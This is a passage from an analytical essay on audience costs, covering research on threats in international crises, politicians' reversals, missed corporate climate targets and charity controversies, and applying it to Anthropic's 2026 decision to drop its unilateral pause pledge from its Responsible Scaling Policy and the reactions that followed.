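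Kurizaki and Whang (2015), in *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes*, had earlier used a different game and data from the years between the world wars. They too found audience costs in various kinds of regime and larger ones in democracies. They concluded that the costs can be large enough to make war preferable to a concession, the premise Slantchev doubted. However, they assumed that audience costs vary linearly with a country's score on a democracy scale. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, who did not make that assumption, found a correlation of only 0.18 between audience costs and democracy scores.

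Both studies overcome the selection problem by assuming that governments respond to audience costs roughly in line with the theory. The studies can estimate how large the costs would have to be to account for the disputes, but they are a poor test of whether governments consider audience costs at all.

### Whether the other side notices

An audience cost that the opponent doesn't notice still gives the leader a reason to fight, but does nothing to persuade the opponent to give way.

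Kennedy considered his own political risk during the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962 he had warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive missiles in Cuba. On 16 October, after the missiles had arrived, he told his advisers that he should have said he didn't care. A week later his brother Robert told him that he would have been impeached if he had done nothing, and Kennedy agreed.

Snyder and Borghard thought this had more to do with hawkish opinion than with Kennedy's warning. Seventy percent of Americans had wanted tougher measures against Cuba, short of war, even before they learned of the missiles. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later said that domestic politics had been the reason for the warning.

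The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, seems to have given little thought to any of this. His foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told him before the September warning that missiles in Cuba would cause "a political explosion" in the United States, but he went ahead. He seems to have expected Kennedy to keep quiet about them until after the congressional elections in November. Later he demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey, and one of his aides recalled that nobody had realized that doing so publicly would create extra difficulties for the White House.

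But Gromyko did understand American politics, so at least part of the Soviet government was aware of them. Slantchev criticized Trachtenberg for dismissing Gromyko's concern. Khrushchev also backed down in the end, but the danger of nuclear war is enough to explain this, and there is little evidence in the record that he was thinking about how American voters would punish Kennedy.

Other opponents followed domestic opinion closely but drew a different conclusion from it. Nasser's adviser Mohammed Heikal recalled that Nasser had planned to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war, but dropped the idea after seeing film of a huge antiwar rally in London. Nasser concluded from the British public's opposition that Eden's threat was weak. By contrast, according to some scholars, Mao Zedong misread India in 1959 by taking criticism in the Indian press as a sign of what the Indian government wanted.

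Psychologists offer a reason to expect such mistakes. People tend to see an opponent as more united than it is and to attribute its actions to its character instead of the pressures on it. On this account, Khrushchev would have attributed the president's actions to aggression and missed that he was trapped, which the theory requires him to see. This also answers Slantchev, who thought that opponents would have to be persistently dense to overlook a real commitment.

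Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) tested this with an experiment in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*. In October 2025 they recruited 1,404 Americans online and asked them to imagine that a foreign state, Country A, objected to an American military base in a neighboring country. Some participants read that Country A's leader threatened to remove the base by force if the United States did not withdraw, while others read that he made no threat. The researchers also varied whether Country A was a democracy or a dictatorship.

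Participants first judged how likely Country A was to attack. They then learned that the United States had kept its base and Country A had done nothing, and estimated whether Country A's people approved of how their leader had handled the situation.

Participants expected the people of Country A to punish an empty threat. The share who thought the public would approve was 28.6 percentage points lower when the leader had made a threat and not carried it out than when he had made none. A threat also raised the share who thought an attack likely, by 22 points for a democracy and 24 for a dictatorship. Neither result differed significantly between democracies and dictatorships.

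These Americans understood audience costs when a questionnaire asked about them, but nobody prompted Khrushchev that way, and he had his own theories about Kennedy. Takei and colleagues chose ordinary citizens partly because few officials are available for experiments, and small samples can miss small effects. They cited earlier research on threats in which members of the Israeli parliament mostly responded as the American public did. Takei's participants may have thought an attack more likely simply because governments that make threats are usually more willing to fight than those that keep quiet. The experiment did not test whether participants believed the threat because they expected the leader's people to punish him for backing down.

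### Where audience costs may still matter

Snyder and Borghard did find that audience costs played some role when the public was already hawkish and had pressed its leader to make the threat, but they called them a secondary mechanism. The subtraction used earlier shows why. Suppose hawkish voters would cut a leader's approval by 40 points if he conceded an island quietly, and by 50 points if he conceded it after a public threat. He has strong reasons not to concede, but only 10 of the 50 points are an audience cost. A rival who knew the country's politics would have expected most of his resistance before he made any threat.

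Ten points can still matter when a leader is close to indifferent between fighting and conceding. The larger practical effect may be on what leaders say. Leaders who word their threats cautiously, keep minor disputes private and wait for the opposition's support may be doing so to avoid audience costs. Researchers can't measure those avoided costs by counting punished leaders, but such costs would still make a leader's rare unambiguous threat more informative.

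Audiences must also hear about a broken threat before they can punish it. Philip Potter and Matthew Baum analyzed 35 years of military disputes. In a post for LSE, they reported that voters learn about foreign policy blunders only where there is both a strong opposition and widespread, effective media. If either is missing, a leader can abandon a threat with little fear of punishment. The opposition has a motive to expose the retreat, and the media carry the news to voters.

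*Audience Costs, Information, and Credible Commitment Problems* (2016) distinguishes conflicts that arise because governments are unsure of each other's resolve from those that arise because they can't trust each other to keep an agreement. Audience costs may reduce uncertainty about resolve, but the theory gives no reason to expect them to matter when the problem is trust. A country that fears its rival will be twice as strong in ten years may attack now, even if it knows how determined the rival is today. Studies that combine the two kinds of conflict will probably underestimate audience costs in the disputes where they could matter.

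## Reversals by politicians, companies and charities

Almost all the evidence so far concerns threats of war. AI organizations make promises and take positions instead, and they answer to donors, staff and customers. The closest comparisons are politicians who change their minds about domestic policy, companies that miss public targets, charities that drop a program and scientists who admit a mistake.

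### Politicians who change position

Survey experiments generally find that voters think less of a politician who switches positions. Gooch (2022), in *Candidate Repositioning, Valence, and a Backfire Effect from Criticism*, told 2,694 people about a House of Representatives candidate's position on asylum seekers. One group learned only the campaign position, and the others also learned what the candidate did in office. Compared with the campaign-only group's ratings, candidates who kept their position were rated higher on favorability and competence, and candidates who switched were rated lower. This baseline let Gooch separate the punishment for switching from the reward for consistency.

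Earlier research, including work by Tomz and Robert Van Houweling, had also found that changing position can be damaging. Meijers tested this in *The Way She Moves* with 6,957 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. Participants had less trust in candidates who often changed position than in those who seldom did, and were less willing to vote for them. Meijers told PsyPost that the largest effect was on how decisive the candidates seemed. A single reversal should do less damage than frequent ones, so these results probably overstate its effect.

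The penalty for switching also depends on the politician's new position. Gooch cites research finding that people do not punish a politician for moving toward their own view. In two experiments, summarized in Poliscidata's *Changing Positions Can Hurt Politicians*, David Doherty, Conor Dowling and Michael Miller found that switching hurts politicians unless most voters already agree with the new position.

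This can happen even if everyone dislikes inconsistency. Suppose voters rate a politician 20 points higher when she shares their view than when she opposes it, and take 10 points off anyone who has switched. By switching, she gains 10 points with each voter who prefers the new position and loses 30 with each voter who prefers the old one. She breaks even if 75% prefer the new position. If 90% do, her average rating rises by 6 points. The audience cost is still 10 points, because she would be that much more popular if she had always held the new view, but anyone who looked only at her rising approval would miss it.

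### Moral and pragmatic stances

Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017), in *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?*, tested whether people judge a leader's change of mind differently depending on whether his original stand was moral (the death penalty is wrong) or pragmatic (it costs too much). In scenarios about the death penalty and same-sex marriage, people saw the moral leader's change as hypocrisy rather than brave growth. They also judged him less effective and less worthy of support than a leader who abandoned a pragmatic stand.

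Kreps and colleagues attribute this to people's belief that moral stances are stronger commitments. Kreps told the University of Utah that leaders who take a moral stance look inspiring and persuasive at first, and look worse only if they change their minds. In the terms used here, moral language is a way of tying one's hands, because a speaker who says "this is wrong" gains more support than one who says "this won't work", but loses more by backing down.

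Fritz (2023), in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, objects that studies like this leave out the details people normally use to tell a real change of mind from pandering. A voter might know whether the new view was popular, or whether the politician lost allies by adopting it. Without such details, participants may assume the worst. This affects the size of the moral penalty, but it explains less well why moral leaders did worse than pragmatic ones, since participants lacked the details in both cases.

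Explanations help politicians who change position, as they did presidents who backed down from a war. Joshua Robison ran two large experiments on American adults, and according to Poliscidata he argues that a politician's explanation can persuade some people that the new position is right and others that the politician had an honest motive for changing. In the invented example, persuading a voter that the new position is right moves that voter from the group where the politician loses 30 points to the group where she gains 10. Persuading voters that her motive was honest reduces the 10 points that everyone takes off.

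### Companies that missed their climate targets

Experiments measure opinions, but companies' public targets offer evidence of what investors and journalists do. Jones (2026) reports in *Emission Impossible* that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025.

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. The companies reported their progress to CDP, an organization that collects climate disclosures. Of the 1,041 companies, 633 (61%) met their targets, 88 (8%) reported missing them, and 320 (31%) stopped reporting on their targets without having met them.

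When 2020 arrived, the financial statements of the Finnish airline Finnair didn't mention its climate target for that year, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

Jiang and colleagues could work out whether a company would have met its target if the target was a fixed amount of emissions. Of the companies with such targets that had gone quiet, 63% would have missed them. Still, some companies may have dropped an old target because they had adopted a more ambitious one. Only 15% of the targets disappeared in 2020, so the pandemic doesn't explain the silence.

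Jiang and colleagues then checked whether companies that missed their targets were penalized compared with those that met them. They found no significant penalty in share prices or trading volume when the results came out, or in shareholder proposals, the tone of media coverage or rating agencies' environmental scores, except that one agency gave lower scores to companies that missed easy targets. With only 88 admitted failures, they could have overlooked a small penalty, but their results make a large one unlikely. They also checked whether audiences had reacted earlier, when companies fell behind, or had excused failures because of the pandemic, but neither explained the result.

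Announcing a target brought companies more favorable media coverage and higher environmental scores, but it did not raise their share prices. News outlets covered the announcements of 89 companies but the final results of only 51. A company with no intention of cutting its emissions could therefore gain from promising to cut them and face no penalty later. In Fearon's model a threat is informative because bluffers are afraid of being caught, but companies that bluffed about emissions had little to fear. Jiang and colleagues found that companies that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records. They suggest that some of these companies had noticed the lack of penalties and promised cuts they did not mean to make.

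Investors punish companies for missing other kinds of targets. Jiang and colleagues cite research showing that when a company misses its earnings target, its share price falls, the press criticizes it, and its chief executive may lose a bonus or the job. Companies announce earnings on set dates, under accounting standards that regulators enforce. Emissions targets had no comparable system, so investors would have had to search for whether a company had met its target.

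### A charity that reversed twice

Susan G. Komen for the Cure, an American breast cancer charity, was hurt much more by a much smaller decision. It had been giving Planned Parenthood, which provides reproductive health care including abortions, about $680,000 for breast cancer screening. On 31 January 2012, the Associated Press reported that Komen had adopted a rule against funding organizations under government investigation. The rule excluded Planned Parenthood, which a Republican congressman was investigating.

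Planned Parenthood raised more than $400,000 in the first day, Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, pledged up to $250,000, and more than two dozen senators wrote to Komen, according to KFF Health News' *As Komen Defends Itself, Planned Parenthood Rakes In Substitute Funds*. On Thursday Komen's founder, Nancy Brinker, told reporters that the charity would not reconsider. She also questioned whether Planned Parenthood was the best choice for funding, because it sent women elsewhere for mammograms. The Los Angeles Times' *Komen reverses decision to deny funding to Planned Parenthood* noted that this was not the reason Komen had first given. On Friday Komen apologized and said it would change the rule and keep funding Planned Parenthood's existing grants, according to WBUR's *Komen Reverses Decision* (2012).

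The table shows Komen's income from contributions, sponsorships and race entry fees. The first three figures come from Nonprofit Quarterly (2014) and the last from Susan G. Komen's *Consolidated Financial Statements and Supplementary Information*.

| Year to the end of March | Income | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $367 million | |
| 2012 | $348 million | −5% |
| 2013 | $270 million | −22% |
| 2014 | $228 million | −15% |

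The quarrel happened in the last two months of the 2012 financial year, so nearly all of its effect should appear from 2013 onward. If income had kept falling by 5%, Komen would have taken in about $330 million in 2013, some $60 million more than it did. That shortfall is almost 90 times the amount it had been giving Planned Parenthood.

Several executives also left, and Brinker announced she would step down as chief executive. In January 2014 a spokeswoman said the numbers were stabilizing and angry supporters were coming around. She blamed the drop partly on the economy and competition from other charity events, according to an Associated Press report in TheBlaze, *Susan G. Komen for the Cure Contributions Plummet After Planned Parenthood Controversy* (2014). There was a further fall of 15% in the financial year that ended two months later, and Komen cut spending on awards and grants by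 about a quarter.

Other charities' fundraising can be used to check the spokeswoman's explanation. The NonProfit Times' *Komen Race Revenue Limping Along* reports that the 30 largest American series of fundraising events raised $1.667 billion in 2013, down from $1.711 billion in 2012. Komen's two series accounted for about $35 million of that $44 million drop, so the other series together barely declined. This suggests the economy was not the main cause. But the only other series that fell as steeply was the Avon Foundation's walk for breast cancer, which was not involved in the dispute. Some donors may have been tiring of breast cancer walks in general, or Komen's troubles may have put them off similar events.

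The Komen case comes unusually close to separating the cost of backing down from the cost of the policy. Komen had funded Planned Parenthood before 2012 and agreed to continue afterward, so a donor who cared only about that policy had little reason to leave for good. Some donors who stayed away probably concluded that Komen's leaders were political or incompetent. Others may have learned for the first time that Komen funded Planned Parenthood and objected to that. Only the donations lost from the first group are part of an audience cost.

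It is also unclear which of the two reversals did the damage. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Komen CEO's Resignation Only Makes Critics Angrier* reports that Komen disappointed many loyal supporters by cutting off Planned Parenthood's funding and upset others by restoring it days later. An organization that backs down partway through a dispute can alienate people on both sides.

### A charity that closed its own program

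Evidence Action, a charity that tests and expands programs for poor people, ran No Lean Season in Bangladesh. The program lent poor rural households money so that one member could travel for work in the hungry months before the rice harvest. In November 2017 GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors based on evidence, named No Lean Season one of its nine top charities. GiveWell estimated that the program did about five times as much good per dollar as giving people cash.

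That year Evidence Action expanded the program from 16,268 households to 158,155 and tested it in a randomized trial. The trial found no sign that the loans led more people to travel for work, and no significant effect on income. Evidence Action began discussing the results with GiveWell in July 2018. GiveWell halved its estimate of the program's cost-effectiveness and removed it from the list, and Evidence Action stopped raising money for it.

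GiveWell wrote in *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status* that Evidence Action's openness about the results had increased its confidence in the charity. But GiveWell had also changed its own recommendation, so it had an interest in presenting the episode as good practice. Nobody has published a comparison of Evidence Action's total donations before and after the reversal, so the only evidence that the charity went unpunished is one influential supporter's statement.

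The trial was only one reason the program closed. In February 2019 Evidence Action heard allegations that its local partner had tried to bribe an official in Bangladesh. An independent investigation could not confirm this, but Evidence Action had already ended the partnership. In *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program*, Evidence Action wrote that finding a new partner might take one or two years, which it thought was too long for a program whose trial had been disappointing. It let individual donors ask to move part of their gifts to another of its programs.

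Evidence Action had less to retract than Komen did. It had placed No Lean Season among its experimental programs and said it expected many of them to fail, so supporters who knew this would have seen the closure as the charity doing what it had said it would do. GiveWell withdrew its recommendation, which mattered to the program's funding, but this was not an audience cost because GiveWell was responding to a trial in which the program worked less well than expected.

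### The penalty people expect and the penalty they find

Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, compared how much scientists expect being wrong to hurt their reputations with how much they say it would lower their opinion of a colleague. They recruited 281 published scientists, most of them psychologists. Half imagined that another laboratory had tried twice to replicate one of their studies, found no effect, and published and blogged about the failure. The other half imagined this happening to a colleague.

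In each half, some participants read that the original scientist had posted online that "it looks like I was wrong," while others read that the scientist still thought the effect was real. They all then answered 15 questions about the scientist's reputation, such as whether others would suspect questionable methods or avoid working with them. Scores ran from 1 to 5, with higher numbers meaning more damage.

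| | Admitted being wrong | Did not admit it |
|---|---|---|
| Damage scientists expected to their own reputation | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| Damage they said they would assign to a colleague | 2.09 | 2.38 |

Scientists expected considerably more damage to themselves than they would assign to others (an average of 2.87 versus 2.24). Colleagues who admitted being wrong also did better than those who refused, but the participants expected about the same damage to themselves whether they admitted the error or not.

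The gap between the rows may exaggerate how wrong the scientists were. Participants who imagined their own failure predicted what other scientists would think, while the rest described what they themselves would think. People may describe themselves as more forgiving than they are. Most participants were recruited through Twitter and professional mailing lists, so they may also have been unusually keen on replication. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* argues that the fear may be justified, citing an experiment in which members of the American public judged a researcher before and after someone failed to repeat her result. Fetterman and Sassenberg also had no group whose work had replicated, so they could compare admitting a failure with refusing to admit it, but could not measure the total damage a failure does.

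The British members of parliament whom Tomz interviewed may also have overestimated voters' anger. The decision to back down depends more on the reaction people expect than on the reaction they would get. An organization that overestimates its audience's anger will keep promises it could safely have broken, which makes its promises more reliable, but it will also defend positions it no longer believes in.

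### What separates cheap reversals from expensive ones

These cases differ in whether the stance was moral, whether the audience was organized, whether the organization gave a reason, and whether it disclosed the reversal before anyone else did.

| Case | Moral stance | Organized audience | Gave a reason | Spoke first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komen | Yes, to its critics | Yes | Two in three days | No | Income fell 22% the next year |
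| Companies that went quiet about climate targets | Partly | No | No | No | No penalty found |
| FedEx and Kraft Heinz, which admitted missing theirs | Partly | No | FedEx did | Yes | Share prices fell |
| No Lean Season | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Praise from GiveWell |
| Scientist who admits an error | No | Loosely | Yes | No | Less damage than refusing |

Komen and Evidence Action both had organized audiences. But Komen's reasons changed, it did not speak first, and its critics saw a moral issue. Comparing the two charities cannot show which of these differences mattered. The experiments by Kreps and colleagues are better evidence on moral stances because they changed little else. Komen's case fits their result, but Komen gave an administrative reason and its critics still saw the decision as being about abortion. This suggests that an organization doesn't fully control whether its audience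 treats a position as moral.

An organized audience punishes faster and more heavily, but only if it wants to punish. Within two days, Planned Parenthood had donors, senators and a sympathetic press ready, and they wanted the money restored. GiveWell was also watching closely, but it wanted good evidence and approved of a charity that produced some. Criticism can even help its target, as in Gooch's experiment, where attacks on the candidate for flip-flopping backfired when they came from unelected groups.

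Giving reasons helped in almost every experiment, but it did not help Komen. Brinker's second explanation, on the Thursday, made Komen's first explanation, a rule about investigations, harder to believe, because a charity that had really acted on that rule would not have needed another reason. FedEx did better in one respect, because industry journalists began writing about the shortage of low-carbon aviation fuel after the company gave it as its reason.

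Whether it helps to disclose a failure first seems to depend on whether the audience would have found out anyway. Sixteen of the companies that missed their climate targets said so clearly in their own reports, and the press covered three of those failures. It covered none of the other 392 companies that had missed or abandoned a target. Relative to what market movements would predict, Kraft Heinz's shares fell 5.8% and FedEx's fell 4.2% after articles with the failure in the headline. Two share prices are weak evidence, but Jiang and colleagues worried that audiences may punish the honest companies most.

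The scientists, by contrast, could not protect themselves by staying silent, because the other laboratory had already published its results. Admitting the error could only help. Suppose that a missed target does 10 units of harm to an organization if somebody else exposes it and 6 if the organization admits it. Silence then does less harm on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 60%. That chance was close to zero for the climate targets and 100% for a failed replication. Komen said nothing until the Associated Press had the story, and then had to explain itself to people who were already angry.

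## Whether AI labs pay for dropping a safety commitment

An AI lab that drops a safety pledge might suffer as Komen did, or it might lose as little as the companies that stopped mentioning their climate targets. Four conditions must hold before it bears an audience cost. People must have heard the pledge and must find out that the lab has dropped it. The pledge must be specific enough for outsiders to recognize a breach. A promise not to train a stronger model before installing a particular safeguard is easier to check than a promise to take safety seriously, which a lab can claim to be keeping whatever happens. The people who notice must see the change as a broken promise rather than a sensible correction. They must also be able to withdraw something the lab values.

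The penalty for dropping a safety commitment depends on how many people hear about it, how many of them think the lab broke a promise, and how many of those leave. Suppose one customer in ten hears about a reversal, half of those think the lab broke a promise, and one in ten of that half switches to another supplier. The lab loses 0.5% of its customers. If all of its safety researchers hear about it and the other proportions are the same, it loses 5% of them. Either loss is an audience cost only if the people who left would have stayed with a lab that had never made the pledge.

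| Audience | What it can withdraw | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Their work, and their willingness to defend the lab in public | Many hold shares that gain value if the lab keeps releasing models |
| Recruits | Applications, and willingness to turn down other offers | Other labs may have promised even less |
| Customers | Subscriptions and contracts | A pause would deny them better models |
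| Investors | Capital | They usually benefit when a limit on growth disappears |
| Regulators and legislators | Their patience with voluntary promises | They may want the industry to move fast |
| Critics and independent researchers | Cooperation, praise and the benefit of the doubt | Most have little that the lab needs in the short run |

Staff and critics read safety policies, so they are the most likely to notice a breach. Customers and investors could do the lab the most damage, but they also have the most to gain if it never pauses.

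### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its RSP is the fullest test so far. The first version, which took effect on 19 September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous pathogens (Anthropic 2023). Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example with biological weapons, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself without help. Each level required security measures before Anthropic trained such a model and further measures before it released one.

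Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to install these measures, and it printed that sentence in bold. It would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective computing power and every three months, and stop training if a test showed a model nearing the next level before the safeguards were ready. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

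Anthropic ruled out one excuse in advance when it wrote, in a footnote on how it measured risk, that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It reserved the right to revise the policy with its board's approval, but expected most revisions to be small. The only substantial loosening it described was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly pursuing more powerful AI.

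Anthropic also publicized the pledge. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written in response to the British government, described the policy as one the company was adopting unilaterally and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Loosens Safety Pledge to Compete With Its AI Peers* quotes Sarah Myers West, who co-directs a research institute critical of the industry, as taking the policy to mean that Anthropic would stop building AI tools it could not control.

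Over the next two years Anthropic made smaller changes that were easier to miss, which are listed in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it had built a model at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it widened the group of insiders whom ASL-3 security did not have to stop.

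### What it withdrew in 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the general promise to pause. The new version separates the measures Anthropic will take whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone (Anthropic 2026). The recommendations include security strong enough to resist theft by states.

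The table compares what Anthropic committed to in 2023 with what it commits to now if it has a "highly capable" model and cannot show that the model's risks are contained. The term covers models that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as AI or weapons.

| Situation | 2023 policy | Policy as of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
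| Every leading rival can make a strong safety case | Pause | Delay until it matches or exceeds the rivals' safety |
| Some leading rival cannot | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | No promise to delay, but it must explain its decision in a published report |

Anthropic expects the third situation, in which the old pledge would have been a heavy burden. Below the "highly capable" level, neither promise to delay applies.

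In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) found that Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place. They described the change as a different starting point. Anthropic used to start from a high standard, which it could lower if rivals did less, under an escape clause it had broadened in 2024. It now starts from a lower standard and promises more only if its rivals do more or it is clearly ahead.

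Two new documents partly replace the pledge. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models, including some that only its own staff use. If it decides to go ahead largely because rivals' models already pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals and grades its own progress on them. Five weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic added wording clarifying that it might still pause in cases the policy did not cover.

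### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic said its tests had been less decisive than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to show that the risk was high. Slower studies were also ambiguous, and stronger models had arrived by the time they ended. Anthropic added that American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to install some of the later safeguards alone. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models," Futurism reported.

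The fullest defense came from Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea of RSPs in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and led the rewrite after joining Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) described the original purpose in terms very close to audience costs. A company would work hard on safeguards because falling short of its own public standard would be embarrassing. He thought this had worked for ASL-3. In his view, Anthropic had made its models harder to trick into helping with biological and chemical weapons than it would have without the policy, because many departments had to cooperate and everyone knew the company had declared the goal.

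Karnofsky thought it had failed for the higher levels. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching those levels within about two years, and he saw no way to install the expected protections in that time without a pause that might last years. He expected that pausing alone would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its rivals. He also thought the prospect of a forced pause was distorting the company's risk assessments. He had wanted the change for about a year, and preferred to make it before Anthropic reached those levels because a last-minute change would look worse.

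In the experiments on presidents, citing new information removed most or all of the penalty for backing down. Karnofsky largely gave up that excuse when he wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were not recent news and presented the change as a correction of design flaws. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had recognized from the start that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. Under Smith's model of how voters judge ability, a leader who could have known the relevant facts when he made a commitment should lose more credit than one who was surprised by events. A reader who accepts that Anthropic was honest in 2026 could therefore still think less of its judgment in 2023.

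Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said he had repeatedly told Anthropic employees that no AI company could protect its models from state-backed hackers without drastic measures, and that Anthropic would change the standard before it had to meet it. Karnofsky defended the company, pointing out that hopes for regulation were much higher in 2023, when Britain was about to host an AI safety summit and the White House was about to issue an executive order.

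### Whether it broke a promise

Habryka called the change "a meaningful breaking of a promise" in a comment on Karnofsky's post. He said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. His best evidence was an old written exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy.

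Hubinger replied in 2026 that he had been describing the limits the policy set, and had not claimed that those limits would never change. He added that he had always said RSPs would work only if governments turned them into regulation. Habryka compared this to assuring a worried user that a website's privacy policy forbids sharing his messages, then changing the policy a week later and sharing them.

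People at Anthropic disagreed about how much to concede. Kaplan told TIME, "I don't think we're making any kind of U-turn." Karnofsky noted that the company had always been able to revise the policy, but accepted that people could easily have thought it had made a binding commitment to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Drake Thomas, another employee, went further, saying that many of his colleagues had presented the commitments in 2023 and 2024 as much more ironclad than they proved to be. He included himself among those who had acted poorly and thought the criticism was deserved.

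Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thanked Anthropic for admitting the change before it had to act on it. But in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he also argued that the company had broken promises people had relied on, and that having a good reason to break a promise does not remove the consequences.

Neither he nor Habryka thought that Anthropic should pause merely because its old policy required it. Habryka called the old RSP unworkable and said that the company was right to abandon it but that people should still hold it to account. This is closer to a pure inconsistency cost than anything in the Suez or Iran crises, where nobody could separate anger at the broken threat from anger at the policy. The two are still not fully separate here, because Habryka also thinks for other reasons that Anthropic should stop building stronger models.

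Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to Anthropic dropping the pledge, mainly because it made the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They came to prefer an honest change to the alternatives they saw, which were to pause and fall behind, or to keep the pledge and later use its escape clause. They were also less troubled than some other readers because they had never thought a pause was likely.

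Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of the labs, said he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. An audience that never believed a pledge has little trust to withdraw when a lab drops it. A lab that has persuaded its critics therefore has more trust to lose by reversing than one that has persuaded nobody.

### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic most clearly lost trust among its critics. When Thomas described the company as "committed" to one of the new reporting rules, Habryka objected that it should now say only that it was "intending" to follow the rule. Mowshowitz agreed that the company's statements were now only statements of intent. Both saw this as part of a pattern, since many people had earlier believed that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, and it then did. Habryka said that repeated disappointments made it hard to have anything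 but an adversarial relationship with the company. He also praised Karnofsky's post and hoped it would lead to better communication.

The company may also have benefited from the pledge while people believed it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, said that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were readier to consider strict ones. Thomas agreed that the RSP had played some role in recruitment but disputed the claim about regulation, saying that the company had meant the RSP to make regulation easier by showing that such rules could work. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the pledge brought benefits for more than two years before it caused any loss, much as the emissions targets did.

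Departures caused by the change are hard to find. Mowshowitz's article, published five weeks after the change, quotes about a dozen critics but names nobody who resigned over it. A count of resignations after 24 February would also miss anyone who objected and left before the change was public. Thomas said that staff could see discussion of something like the new policy as early as January 2025 and had wide access to similar drafts for at least three months before publication. Those who stayed may have agreed with the change or had too much to lose by leaving.

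Customers did not visibly punish Anthropic for the 24 February reversal either. Its reported annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $14 billion on 12 February to more than $30 billion on 6 April.

This rules out a large exodus, but not a smaller loss. Revenue was growing by an average of about 1.4% a day, so if the reversal had cost Anthropic 5% of its customers' spending, it would have delayed the company's reaching $30 billion by less than four days. Nobody knows what revenue would have been if Anthropic had kept the pledge or never made one. The reversal could also have repelled some customers and pleased others, leaving total revenue unchanged. Businesses that build products on Claude might have welcomed it, because they have reason to worry about a supplier that might pause.

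Investors' reactions are no easier to interpret. Anthropic later raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, but its investors were buying a share in a fast-growing company that had just removed a possible limit on its growth. The higher valuation shows only that any trust the company lost mattered less to them than its prospects.

The political climate that Anthropic gave as a reason for dropping the pledge also left legislators little reason to penalize it. Karnofsky thought regulators might conclude that companies' safety talk meant little, or that safety could not be left to companies, and he considered both conclusions largely true. California and New York had already passed laws that require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic uses a separate document to comply with such laws, so it could rewrite its voluntary policy without changing that document.

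The effect on rivals could matter more than any of these. Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies that had adopted frameworks like the RSP, and feared that some would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken theirs without publishing anything like its Risk Reports. Karnofsky hoped that other companies would copy the new policy. He did not believe that any leading company would pause for long because of a document like the RSP, so he saw little harm in companies admitting that they wouldn't. OpenAI had already loosened its framework in April 2025, giving itself room to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

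A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's article complained that people worried about AI safety were punishing Anthropic for breaking its promises more than they punished OpenAI for taking safety less seriously in the first place. If that is generally true, rival labs have a reason to promise less.

### OpenAI's computing pledge and Google's weapons pledge

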